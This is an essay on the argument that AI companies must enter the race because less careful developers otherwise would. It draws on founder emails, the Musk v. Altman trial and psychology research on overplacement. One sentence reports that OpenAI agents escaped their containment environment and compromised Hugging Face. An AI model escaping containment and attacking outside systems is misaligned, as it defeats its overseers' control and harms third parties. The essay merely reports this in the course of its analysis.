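# Overconfidence when every AI developer believes itself the careful one

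## The argument that someone less careful will build it, and the companies founded on it

A frontier AI developer, or "developer" here, is a company or state project that builds, or could build, the most capable AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI are among the best known. They aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly any intellectual work as well as people, or superintelligence, which would do that work far better.

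Some leaders of these developers have said publicly that an AI system could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of control. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), quotes several such statements. Shortly before co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization at between 10 and 25 percent. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, once gave the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI as "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%."

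Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes two ways AI development could go badly. First, nobody yet knows how to train a very powerful system to behave well reliably, and people may miss the bad moves of a system that outthinks them, as a chess novice misses a grandmaster's. Second, rapid progress could upset employment and the balance of power between nations, and set off races in which companies or governments, each expecting a rival to get there first, hurry to deploy systems they have no good reason to trust.

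The obvious option for someone who believes all this is to leave the technology alone. Several founders who say they believe it built AI companies instead. Their usual reason, called here the entry argument, is that a less careful developer will build the technology anyway, so it is better that they do. Anthropic restated this argument in January 2026 in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character and values it wants for its AI model, Claude. The company calls its existence "a calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier rather than leave it to others who care less.

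### The four premises

Spelled out, the entry argument has four premises.

1. Someone will build the technology whether or not we do.
2. We are safer than whoever would build it in our place.
3. Our entry changes who wins, or how the others behave.
4. Our entry adds less risk than it removes.

A founder's argument needs all of its premises, including the premise that people cannot prevent the technology. If they could, a founder who fears it would do better to help prevent it. This premise is the least examined step in most founding statements, and it has looked less secure since Altman and Amodei both argued in September 2026 for slowing development, as Umoh reported in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (2026).

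Founders have described more than one way their entry might change the outcome. The simplest is to win, or at least to be strong enough to counterbalance whoever is ahead. Amodei has put more emphasis on setting an example. Fortune (2025) describes his hope for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to build safer systems, and Anthropic's early publication of a responsible scaling policy, a set of public rules for managing risk as models grow more capable. Anthropic also argues, in *Core Views*, that some safety research is possible only on the largest models, so somebody who cares about safety has to have them. In notes on *Core Views*, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak objects that the company never explains why other labs would pay attention to its safety work, and that it passes over the large incentives to accelerate that its founders, funders and staff would all face.

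The claim that a careful developer removes more risk than it adds by entering the field has had critics inside the field from the beginning. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers wrote to Musk that the new organisation's plan to publish its work openly "may increase the risk to the world". Musk forwarded the message to the other founders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research lead, conceded that if AI capability jumped suddenly, and if safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He said OpenAI would share less as it got closer to building AI. His reply did not address whether one more well-funded laboratory would speed everybody up. Two years later Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher then at Tesla, warned Musk that a lab which could not keep up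 with Google but went on publishing might be "making things worse". Both exchanges are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails from court exhibits and OpenAI's own posts.

Anthropic acknowledged the same danger in 2023, when it wrote that it must make every effort to avoid safety-motivated research accelerating the deployment of dangerous technology. It called the trade-off a balancing act.

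The argument's premises depend on each other. Let *g* be the perceived safety gap, which is how much less likely a founder thinks catastrophe is if their own company wins instead of a rival. Let *q* be the chance that entering turns a rival's win into the founder's. Let *c* be race pressure, the chance of catastrophe that one more developer adds by making every developer hurry. Ignoring any other effect on how rivals behave, entry lowers the total risk only if *q* × *g* is greater than *c*.

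Suppose a founder thinks that a rival's victory carries a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and the founder's own victory 10 percent, so that *g* is ten percentage points. If the new company has a one in five chance of taking the rival's place, entering the race removes two points of risk. On these numbers, entering is the right choice if the extra hurry it causes adds less than two points. But if the founder has misjudged the gap and it is really three points, entering removes only 0.6 of a point, and is the wrong choice even if the hurry adds just one.

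Founders have not always thought *q* was large, either. In February 2018 Musk wrote to two OpenAI colleagues that even merging their efforts with Tesla would give only a small probability of being a counterweight to Google, though he added, "It just isn't zero." With a *q* that small, entry does good only if the safety gap is very wide.

The second premise, the claim to be safer, is the subject here. The other three are difficult forecasts about the world, which outsiders can debate on roughly equal terms with founders. When founders claim to be safer, they are judging themselves, and the comparison flatters them.

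The argument for entering the field requires a founder to believe only that their company would be more careful than whichever developer would otherwise lead. A founder can believe this and still think that others could build AI safely. After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, criticised Amodei in 2025, Anthropic replied through Fortune that Amodei "has never claimed that 'only Anthropic' can build safe and powerful AI", which is consistent with the argument. Several developers can also make the claim without contradicting each other, since five could each be safer than a sixth. The claims conflict when developers make them about one another, as they have since at least 2018.

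A developer can also be safer than its rivals and still be far from safe. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Anthropic benefits from being judged relative to other developers. In their view, no team using anything like present methods could build a superintelligence without catastrophe. If they are right, every developer's *g* is close to zero, because a careful developer would cause a catastrophe just as a careless one would.

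### Google as the careless rival, 2015 to 2018

The earliest clear version of the argument in the court record is an email that Altman sent to Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a sort of Manhattan Project under a nonprofit. A month later he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed to everything.

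Altman's email gives no evidence that Google was careless. That evidence comes from Musk, who sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman in 2024 for abandoning the nonprofit mission, and who testified when the case came to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk told the jury that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future, as Roytburg reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026). In a fuller account of the quarrel, which Yudkowsky and Soares quote, Page expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources and the best to win. Musk also testified that Page lacked concern about AI safety, according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. Google was also huge, with the money,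 the computers and the talent, and Musk testified that "There was no counterbalance," according to The Journal's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman*.

The case against Google rested on Google's lead and on one participant's account of a private conversation. Musk had been giving that account for years before the court case, but it concerns one executive's attitude. In their emails from those years, none of the founders examined what DeepMind, the Google-owned company doing the work, was actually doing about safety, and no outside body had yet begun to rate developers on it. People near the top of the supposedly careless rival shared the fear, including Legg, a DeepMind founder whose extinction estimate ran up to 50 percent.

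The emails also show that "less careful" covered two separate complaints. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman recalled Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and said they shared it. That fear about who would hold power is different from the fear that the builders would lose control of the machine. A developer might deserve one complaint and not the other, but founders seldom separated them.

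The founders were more tactful in public than among themselves. Brockman hoped that OpenAI would enter the field "as a neutral group". The opening paragraphs that Musk and Altman drafted for the launch announcement in December 2015 mention no rival. They give the goal as advancing digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, free of any obligation to make money, and set OpenAI apart only by its structure, as a nonprofit in a field of corporations. The New Yorker's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* describes a board with a duty to put humanity's safety above the company's success. On launch day, however, Musk told the staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" but had right on their side.

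By January 2018 the claim had become stronger and more specific. Brockman, answering a gloomy message from Musk about Google's lead, wrote that "we uniquely are on trajectory to solving safety (at least in broad strokes)" within three years. He called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool and contrasted its safety effort with the "fig leaf" that Musk had noticed at other institutions. This is the second premise in its purest form, and unusually it came with a deadline, which passed in early 2021. In 2023 Anthropic, whose founders included people who had led the work on OpenAI's GPT-3 model, wrote that no one knew how to train very powerful systems to be robustly helpful, honest and harmless. The setting matters, because Brockman was trying to keep a rich backer who was about to leave; Musk's resignation from the board took effect in February 2018. But if Brockman believed the forecast,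 he was badly wrong, and if he didn't, it shows how useful the claim was for raising money.

In 2015 OpenAI founders Musk, Altman, Sutskever and Brockman agreed that the untrustworthy people were at Google, but by 2017 they had turned the argument on each other. When they discussed a for-profit company that year, Musk wanted control of it. Sutskever and Brockman replied that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an AGI dictatorship, so it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator if you chose to". In the same message they told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement either, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation.

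### Anthropic, and OpenAI as the careless rival

In 2021 a group of OpenAI researchers and managers left and founded Anthropic. The best known of them, Dario Amodei, had been OpenAI's vice president of research and before that a scientist at Google Brain, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' introduction to a public interview with him. He had thus worked at Google, which OpenAI's founders distrusted, and then at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic.

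The company's written case for itself does not name any other developers. *Core views* gives reasons for the company to exist that would hold even if every other developer were conscientious: AI may have an enormous impact soon, nobody is confident that it will go well, and the necessary research needs an institution that can both work with large models and put safety first. Only the last reason hints at a comparison. *Claude's Constitution* later makes the comparison explicit by referring to "developers less focused on safety".

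In interviews, Anthropic's founders name OpenAI as the rival, but their accounts of why they left it vary with the year and the speaker. In an exchange printed by Fortune (2023), Dario Amodei first cited a belief that the group held more strongly than most of their colleagues, that more computing power would keep making models better with almost no end in sight. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that they were "running towards something versus running away from something". Dario Amodei's later explanations are harsher. The Decoder reports him as saying that the reason was a loss of trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, not technical disagreement. He had led the GPT-3 project, yet people at the top made the key decisions on governance, safety studies and releases. In a Bloomberg interview of June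 2026, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he again cited distrust and dishonesty. Business Today (2026) quotes him as saying that there was no point in arguing when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them."

Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, so they were in a far better position to judge it than Musk and Altman were to judge Google. Other insiders have since said similar things under oath. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), former OpenAI board members testified in 2026 that they had removed Altman as chief executive in 2023 over a pattern of behaviour involving honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that Altman did not always tell the truth. Altman answered "I believe so" when Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy.

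Still, the charge is about character. A leader who misleads a board may well also cut corners on safety, and it would be strange to ignore that. But in their interviews, the departing group didn't explain how to get from that charge to a number for *g*. They were also speaking as competitors, years after the event.

### xAI, Safe Superintelligence, Microsoft and the newcomers of 2026

Musk founded xAI in 2023, eight years after helping to found OpenAI as a check on Google. In June 2025 he explained the decision using only part of the entry argument. He said that AI was happening whether or not he took part, "So you can either be a spectator or a participant", and that he preferred to participate. He did not say in these remarks that xAI would be safer than other developers. He thought the outcome would most likely be good, and added that even if it weren't, he would like to be alive to see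 it. Yudkowsky and Soares quote the remarks as an example of people who find the race inevitable and join it.

Musk did make the comparison on the witness stand the following spring. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) describes him telling the jury that the way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money on it. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, asked what Musk knew about the company's safety protocols. Musk answered that a company seeking profit couldn't be safe. Asked about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for a developer's report on a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests, he replied, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" Musk also acknowledged that xAI is for-profit.

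That answer is the only point in this record where someone under oath had to give evidence for calling a rival less careful. The evidence was a general rule about profit, which counts against xAI as much as OpenAI. xAI's chatbot Grok had also posted racist messages and generated explicit images of children, though Axios noted that this had not come up in the first week of the trial.

Sutskever, who had joined the vote to remove Altman, left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Its launch statement promised a single product and a business model that would insulate safety from short-term commercial pressure. The statement names no rival, but the promise makes little sense unless other developers are failing to resist that pressure. Bloomberg reports that Sutskever testified he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the board acted.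 The pattern resembles Anthropic's, in that an insider privately distrusted a rival while the public text contrasted the new company's structure with that of other developers.

Microsoft is a weaker case. In November 2025 its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, announced a team to build what he called humanist superintelligence, which would be kept within limits and serve people. He rejected talk of a race to AGI. His announcement implied that some others were building without such limits, but he accused no one in particular and gave no evidence. Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest backer, also had commercial reasons to want a team that could build frontier models.

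Two organisations that came to notice in 2026 show that people can enter the field, or work beside it, without arguing that someone less careful will otherwise build the technology. Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up worth $5 billion, wants to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. It advertises a technical approach. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit, looks for ways to make AI safe by design, using mathematical definitions and guarantees in the manner of cryptography. It shares the fear behind the argument, but means to produce foundations for others to build on without entering the race. Worried founders could choose work like RESI's, so those who use the argument to justify entering the race also need to explain why entering is better than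 this alternative.

The programmer Jim Nielsen jokes about how AI labs get founded in *How AI Labs Proliferate*. In the joke, there are 14 competing AI labs, some people decide that they can't trust any of them with superintelligence and must build it themselves, and soon there are 15. Nielsen adds that "we're the responsible ones" is the founding myth of each lab as it spins out of another. This fits OpenAI and Anthropic well and xAI in part, but DeepMind and Microsoft's team did not begin that way.

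### The dispute over motives

People who stand to gain money, fame and power from building AI have a strong motive to look for an argument for building it. The argument that someone less careful will build it may just be a respectable cover for self-interest. The Oakland trial produced a lot of material on this, nearly all of it about OpenAI and Musk.

The most quoted item is Brockman's private journal. In September 2017 he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and the judge cited the passage when she sent the case to trial, according to Roytburg's *Musk vs. Altman* (2026). Later that autumn he wrote that it would be nice to be "making the billions". By the time he testified, his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Altman has said that he holds no direct equity in OpenAI, but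 Musk's lawyers pointed to his interests in companies that do business with it. Altman explained the turn to profit by saying that no other structure could raise the money that safe and powerful AI requires, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). This explanation may be true, but it also shows how widely the entry argument can be applied, because once a founder accepts that the right people have to win, whatever winning requires looks justified.

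Money explains people's motives better in some years than in others. Quartz (2026) quotes Musk saying that he could have started OpenAI as a company in 2015 and chose not to. He gave it about $38 million. The first researchers often turned down higher pay to join. In February 2016 Brockman was offering a $175,000 salary with a $125,000 bonus, and one candidate who was close to accepting earned $800,000 a year at Facebook. Greed is a poor explanation for such choices, though the early staff also got stock in Y Combinator's start-ups.

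By September 2017 things had changed, and the best witnesses are two of the founders. In the message that challenged Musk over control, Sutskever and Brockman admitted to having let the prospect of financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. It was why they had not pressed the question of who would control AGI. I would trust this confession further than the trial testimony if it came to a choice, 

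since its writers had no jury in view and were risking a partnership by making it.

Each side said the other was motivated by power. Savitt told the jury that Musk cares about "Elon Musk being at the top", as Michigan Public (2026) reported, and suggested in cross-examination that Musk's safety concerns grew whenever someone else was in charge. Altman testified that when Musk's co-founders asked what would happen to his control after his death, Musk said that perhaps it should pass to his children. An OpenAI employee told the court that Musk had called him a "jackass" for challenging Musk over AI safety, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). Altman has acknowledged the attraction of power in general terms, writing in an April 2026 post that AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic that makes people do crazy things, as PC Gamer (2026) reported.

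On 18 May 2026 the jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026).

Low estimates of the risk are another possible explanation, but the founders who use the entry argument often give high estimates. Amodei, for example, puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. A founder who thought catastrophe very unlikely wouldn't need the entry argument, because the ordinary reasons for starting a company would be enough.

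Yudkowsky and Soares, who spoke to many of these people before they started their companies, begin with a game theorist's explanation of this puzzle. An engineer may think that everyone will probably die but that one person's choice hardly changes the odds, while the job brings a huge salary and a place among important people. Each person's incentives then push towards a result that nobody wants. They say this explanation has "a grain of truth" but is "somewhat overdoing things". They think ordinary human failings explain more: people get used to frightening risks, fall in love with a hopeful idea, and underestimate a job they have never done before. They suspect that many executives repeat the arguments for danger without feeling them. They add that some people in 2015 did expect the problem to be hard in the way that rocket launches are hard, but that "none of them founded OpenAI", so selection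 also played a part.

Much of this is Yudkowsky and Soares's guesswork about what other people think, and they label it as such, but one part can be checked against the emails. They say that AI researchers now justify their work by pointing to China, and that people didn't say this when OpenAI began. They are right about China. Altman's 2015 email is about Google, and the founders' surviving correspondence doesn't mention China until July 2017, when Musk forwarded a news story about Beijing's plans. But Altman was already making the same kind of argument in that first email, with Google as the worse rival, before there was a company to justify.

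The documents show that the founders used the entry argument, when they used it and about whom, and the private emails show that they did not make it only to the press. The documents cannot show how much the argument motivated them compared with ambition. Litigants chose many of the surviving emails, several of which were pitches to a wealthy man. Far less private correspondence has become public from Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence or Microsoft, so OpenAI's founders may look worse than the others simply because litigation exposed more of their correspondence.

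The motives can also coexist. Brockman's question about the billion dollars and his assurance that OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety were less than five months apart, and he may have meant both. The total risk is the same either way, because a founder who sincerely overrates the safety gap adds as much race pressure as one who only pretends to believe in it.

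## Why people rate their own care above that of others

A founder can greatly exaggerate how much safer their company is than its rivals without being optimistic about AI. Psychologists use "overconfidence" for three different errors, which Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* illustrates with students taking a quiz. A student who thinks he got five answers right when he got three is overestimating his performance. A student who thinks she came top of the class when half the class beat her is overplacing herself relative to others. Overprecision means being too sure of an answer. When researchers ask people for ranges they are 90 percent sure contain a figure such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the right figure less than half the time.

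The entry argument depends on only one of these errors, overplacement. People can make it even when they overestimate their own risk. Smokers, for example, put their own chance of lung cancer too high, yet believe they run less risk than other smokers. A founder could make the same error about AI. Suppose they put the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent if their own company wins and 40 percent if a rival does, when the true figures are 20 and 22. They overestimate the danger from both companies, but they also believe *g* is 15 points when it is really two. Moore and Healy measure overplacement as the believed difference minus the real one, which here is 13 points. A founder's high estimate of the danger, such as Amodei's, is therefore not evidence that the founder has judged rivals fairly.

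Overprecision, or excessive certainty in one's own estimates, makes it harder for people to correct an inflated view of their own care. A founder who is too sure that their company rates 15 points above a rival on care will give too little weight to news that the rival's safety team does good work.

### Drivers, students and Swedish researchers

The best-known evidence on overplacement concerns driving. In 1981 the psychologist Ola Svenson asked people to rank their own safety as drivers against the others in the room. *Overconfidence?* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007) reports that 77 percent of the Swedish participants put themselves in the safer half. A year earlier, Neil Weinstein asked students to compare their prospects, such as the chance of a good job offer before graduation, with those of other students at their college, and on average they rated their own chances better. Psychologists call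 this optimism bias, the tendency to expect better outcomes for oneself than the evidence supports.

Being careful with other people's lives is a moral quality as well as a skill, and people judge their own morals generously too. *Bounded research ethicality* (Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög, 2024) reviews studies in which people rated themselves above others on ethical traits and overestimated how ethically they would behave. People also tend to attribute their good conduct to character and their bad conduct to circumstances.

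Lindkvist and colleagues then tested the pattern on researchers across Sweden. The case is fairly close to that of AI developers, since technically trained people judged how conscientiously they and others work. From September to December 2022, Sweden's statistics agency invited 33,290 people who held or were studying for a doctorate and worked at a state-funded university or college. A third, 11,050, answered. They read eight rules of good research practice, which included telling the truth about one's research, declaring commercial interests and trying to do no harm to people, animals or the environment. Then they rated how far they followed good practice compared with other researchers in their field, on a seven-point scale with "as much as other researchers" in the middle.

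About 55 percent chose the middle of the scale, rating themselves the same as their peers. About 44 percent said they followed good practice more than their peers, and under 1 percent said less. The average answer was 0.65 of a point above the middle, or 0.74 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), which is a fairly large effect. The effect ranged from 0.60 in the humanities to 0.88 in medicine, and the average was above the middle in all 38 subfields with enough respondents.

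A second question was about the respondent's whole field. Sixty-three percent thought their field was about as good as others, 29 percent thought it was better, and 8 percent thought it was worse. The effect was about half as large as for the first question, at 0.35 standard deviations.

Lindkvist and colleagues conclude that these beliefs are inflated, because most of a group cannot be better than its median member. That argument doesn't quite fit their own figures, since 44 percent is not a majority. Every answer could be true if most researchers met the usual standard, many exceeded it and a handful fell short. But this is hard to believe given the other evidence they cite, that questionable practices are common and that researchers report seeing them in others more often than they admit to them. They also concede that people with poor habits may have ignored the invitation, and that asking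 about *bad* practice instead might have produced a smaller effect.

The question about one's field is the closer parallel for AI developers, because a founder's claim is about a company. The weaker of the two results is therefore the more relevant one, and there is other evidence that loyalty to an institution has limits. Allum, Reid and colleagues (2023), in *Researchers on research integrity*, surveyed about 47,000 researchers in Europe and the United States. Of these, 59 percent were very confident that their own research met high standards, but only 37 percent had complete or a great deal of confidence that their management was effective in ensuring such standards. Allum and colleagues did not ask them to compare their employer with others, however, so researchers who doubted their own management may still have thought it better than management elsewhere.

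### How a company comes to overrate its own care

Employees can come to overrate their own company's care without lying or boasting, because they see more of its caution than of a rival's. An engineer sits in the meetings where colleagues worry about a model and knows which launch the team postponed, but sees mainly the launches at a rival company. Moore and Healy note that people think they are more likely than others to show common virtues that nobody can observe, such as honesty, and that this belief is weaker for visible traits such as friendliness. Good intentions about safety are about as hard for outsiders to see as honesty is. OpenAI's founders judged Google as outsiders, relying on Musk's account of a quarrel with Larry Page.

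The word "safe" is also vague enough for each developer to define it by what that developer does well. Benoît and Dubra quote Moore's finding that people rate themselves above average most strongly on "vague, private and subjective attributes", and least on specific, public and measurable ones. The French developer Mistral, for example, publishes the weights of its models, the numbers that make up a trained system, so that its customers can adapt them. In July 2026 it complained to Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that a report on companies' safety practices penalised open-source work. Mistral argues that it is risky for a handful of companies to decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone, and that open models are a check on this risk.

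Mistral may well be right about that. But its definition makes the closed developers the hazard, while one based on controlling who can use a dangerous model would point to Mistral instead. Musk used another definition when he told the Oakland jury that a company seeking profit could not be safe. Each could be sincere, and even correct by their own definition. Developers can't choose their own definition in the entry argument, because *g* is only a difference in the chance of catastrophe.

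People who worry about AI presumably prefer to join the developer they trust most, and some who lose that trust leave, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. This sorting would give every developer a staff that thinks well of it, even if nobody's opinion ever changed. Those who stay may also keep their doubts to themselves. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns for fear of damaging their reputations. If that happens at a frontier developer, its chief executive hears few objections from staff but still learns about rivals' problems from the news.

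When something goes wrong in public, insiders and outsiders can draw opposite lessons from it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in August 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development. OpenAI's staff can treat the pause as proof that their company is careful, while a rival's staff can treat the escape as proof that it is careless.

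Lindkvist and colleagues explain the habit with a model by the management scholars Dolly Chugh and Mary Kern. In this model, people keep improving their view of their own ethics until something threatens it. Then they either behave better or explain the lapse away, for instance by blaming someone else. Lindkvist and colleagues also suspect that people who think themselves more ethical than their peers pay less attention to guidelines, because the guidelines seem meant for others. They present this as speculation, and their survey did not test it.

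### When most people can rationally rate themselves above average

The economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra show in *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011) that perfectly rational people would often rate themselves above average. They conclude that such ratings alone cannot prove overconfidence.

Their earlier paper has an example that can be worked through with 45 drivers. Fifteen are good and never crash, 15 are middling and have a 40 percent chance of crashing in a given year, and 15 are bad and have an 80 percent chance. At first none of them knows which kind they are. After a typical year, six middling drivers and 12 bad ones have crashed. The other 27, or 60 percent, have a clean record. Of those, 15 are good, nine are middling and three are bad, so drivers with a clean record should put their chance of crashing next year at 22 percent, against 40 percent for drivers as a whole. All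 27 have good reason to call themselves better than average, although three of them are bad drivers. The 18 who crashed have, just as reasonably, lowered their opinion of their own driving.

AI developers can't use this defence as it stands. None of them has caused a catastrophe, and each knows this about the others, so a clean record gives no developer reason to think itself more careful than the rest. To rationally rate itself above its rivals, a developer would need evidence about itself that it lacks about them.

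In an example from Benoît and Dubra, one of two firms is better than the other, but neither knows which. Each privately takes a test that the better firm always passes and the worse firm passes half the time. There is a 50 percent chance that both pass, and if they do, each rationally believes it has a two in three chance of being the better firm.

Suppose the firms are AI developers, and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if the better one wins and 20 percent if the worse one does. A developer that knows only that it passed the test puts the risk at 13.3 percent if it wins and 16.7 percent if its rival wins, so each sees a *g* of 3.3 points in its own favour. If they then compare results and find that both passed, neither has grounds to think itself better, and *g* falls to zero for both. Each developer's belief was rational only while it didn't know the other's result. Real developers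 seldom see each other's internal tests, but they know that their rivals are also convinced of their own care. A founder who keeps a large *g* after learning this needs a reason to think that their own conviction is better evidence than their rivals' is.

There is also a limit to how many rational people can rank themselves near the top. Benoît and Dubra prove that in a large group, at most 40 percent can rationally think they are more likely than not to be in the top 20 percent. Rational beliefs have to average out to the truth, and if 60 percent of people each had at least an even chance of being in the top 20 percent, at least 30 percent would be expected to be there, which is impossible. In general, the limit is twice the size of the top group. Among five developers, then, no more than two should usually believe that they are probably the safest, though in such a small group luck could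 sometimes mislead more. By this standard, Svenson's Swedish drivers could be rational, but his American drivers could not, because 46 percent of them put themselves in the top 20 percent for skill. That is six points above the limit, rather than the 26 points a naive reading would suggest.

A better test is to ask people for probabilities. In *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013) asked 74 students at Carnegie Mellon University how likely they were to finish in the top half on an easy quiz, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers. Their answers should have averaged 50 percent, or at most 52 because of rounding, but they averaged 67.2 percent.

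The breakdown of that figure matters more for AI than the average does. Students who got all five practice questions right gave themselves a 71 percent chance of success, and 71 percent of them succeeded. Those who got three or four right gave themselves nearly the same chance, but only about 40 percent succeeded. So although the best students judged themselves accurately, nobody could have identified them by asking how confident they were.

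In a companion experiment with 129 people, Benoît and colleagues told some participants that the quiz measured intelligence, and that intelligent people tend to be richer and live longer. This didn't change how readily people bet on themselves, so vanity may matter less here than one would think. But overstating one's chances by 30 points cost only about $3 on average in this experiment and less than 54 cents in the one with 74 students, and some people enjoy betting on themselves. Of four other studies that Benoît and colleagues accept as proper tests, two found overplacement and two didn't.

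### Whether making AI safe feels easy or hard

People tend to overrate themselves relative to others on tasks that most people manage fairly well, such as driving, following research rules and answering simple quizzes. On hard tasks the effect reverses. Moore and Healy had 82 people take 18 quizzes of ten questions each and estimate both their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. On the easy quizzes, where the average score was 8.9, people overestimated their standing relative to others by about half a question. On the hard ones, where the average was 0.7, they underestimated it by 1.4 questions, even though they also overestimated their own scores.

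Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know only roughly how they did and know still less about how others did, so they lean on what they expected beforehand. Once a person knows their own score, the best guess about someone else's is

others' score = *w* × (score expected beforehand) + (1 − *w*) × (own score),

where *w* is the share of the uncertainty about a score that comes from differences between people, with the rest coming from the difficulty of the quiz. Collins, in *Overconfidence*, gives the example of a student who expects everyone to get 70 percent in an exam and then gets 90. The exam was probably easier than expected, so the student raises the guess for the others, but only part of the way. With *w* at one half the guess becomes 80, and the student feels superior. If the student had got 40 instead, the same formula would put the others at 55, and the student would feel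 inferior.

People who build AI say that making it safe is very hard. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote in 2026 that no lab had solved alignment (getting a system to pursue what its makers intend) and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios reported. Moore and Healy's account implies that people who find the work this hard will suspect that their rivals are doing better. Pachocki's statement partly fits that prediction, since it puts OpenAI level with other labs. Anthropic made a similarly modest admission in 2023. When Brockman boasted about OpenAI in 2018, he also gave a three-year forecast, so he seems to have thought the problem much easier than Pachocki does.

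That suggests one way to reconcile the theory with the founders' high opinion of themselves. "Making AI safe" covers two jobs. One is to ensure that a system more capable than its makers does what they want, which nobody yet knows how to do. The other is to behave like a careful company, by testing models before release, publishing a safety policy, employing a safety team and sometimes delaying a launch. The second takes effort and money, but a developer that tries can mostly do it, so it resembles careful driving more than an impossible exam. People who rate their own company's care probably have the second job in mind, while *g* depends heavily on the first. Practice may widen the difference, since Moore and Healy report that new drivers think they are worse than average and experienced drivers think they are better.

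Expectations also matter, because in the formula a task is easy or hard only relative to what a person expected. A founder who expected almost nothing to work, and then sees a safety technique succeed, is like the student who was surprised by a 90.

Founders also choose to enter the field. *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry* (Cain, Moore and Haran, 2013) found that people who chose to compete on a hard quiz rated themselves above average on it, although participants as a whole underrated themselves relative to others. Someone who expected to be worse than Google at making AI safe would have had little reason to start a rival on safety grounds.

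### The missing survey of AI developers' staff

The argument so far applies findings about drivers, students and Swedish academics to people who build AI. Direct evidence would come from a survey in which developers' staff compare their own employer's safety with that of its rivals, but nobody appears to have published one. For *New Survey*, the AI governance group GovAI asked 92 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what labs *should* do, and 51 answered. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of safety grades, includes a questionnaire on each company's own approach to whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models, and safety practices and teams.

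A useful survey would ask for probabilities, because a ranking doesn't show how strongly people hold a belief. Staff could estimate the chance of catastrophe if their own employer is the first to build superintelligence, and then the chance for each of four named rivals. The difference is *g*, and reporting it alongside both estimates would show whether staff who think their own employer's risk is high still think its rivals are much worse.

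The survey should also ask employees how likely their own company is to be the safest of the five. Only one company can be the safest, so the five companies' average answers should average about 20 percent. An average of 50 percent would be hard to explain as the result of honest reasoning, but not impossible. Colleagues share most of their evidence, so their answers are not independent, and several companies might have had misleadingly good news about themselves at the same time.

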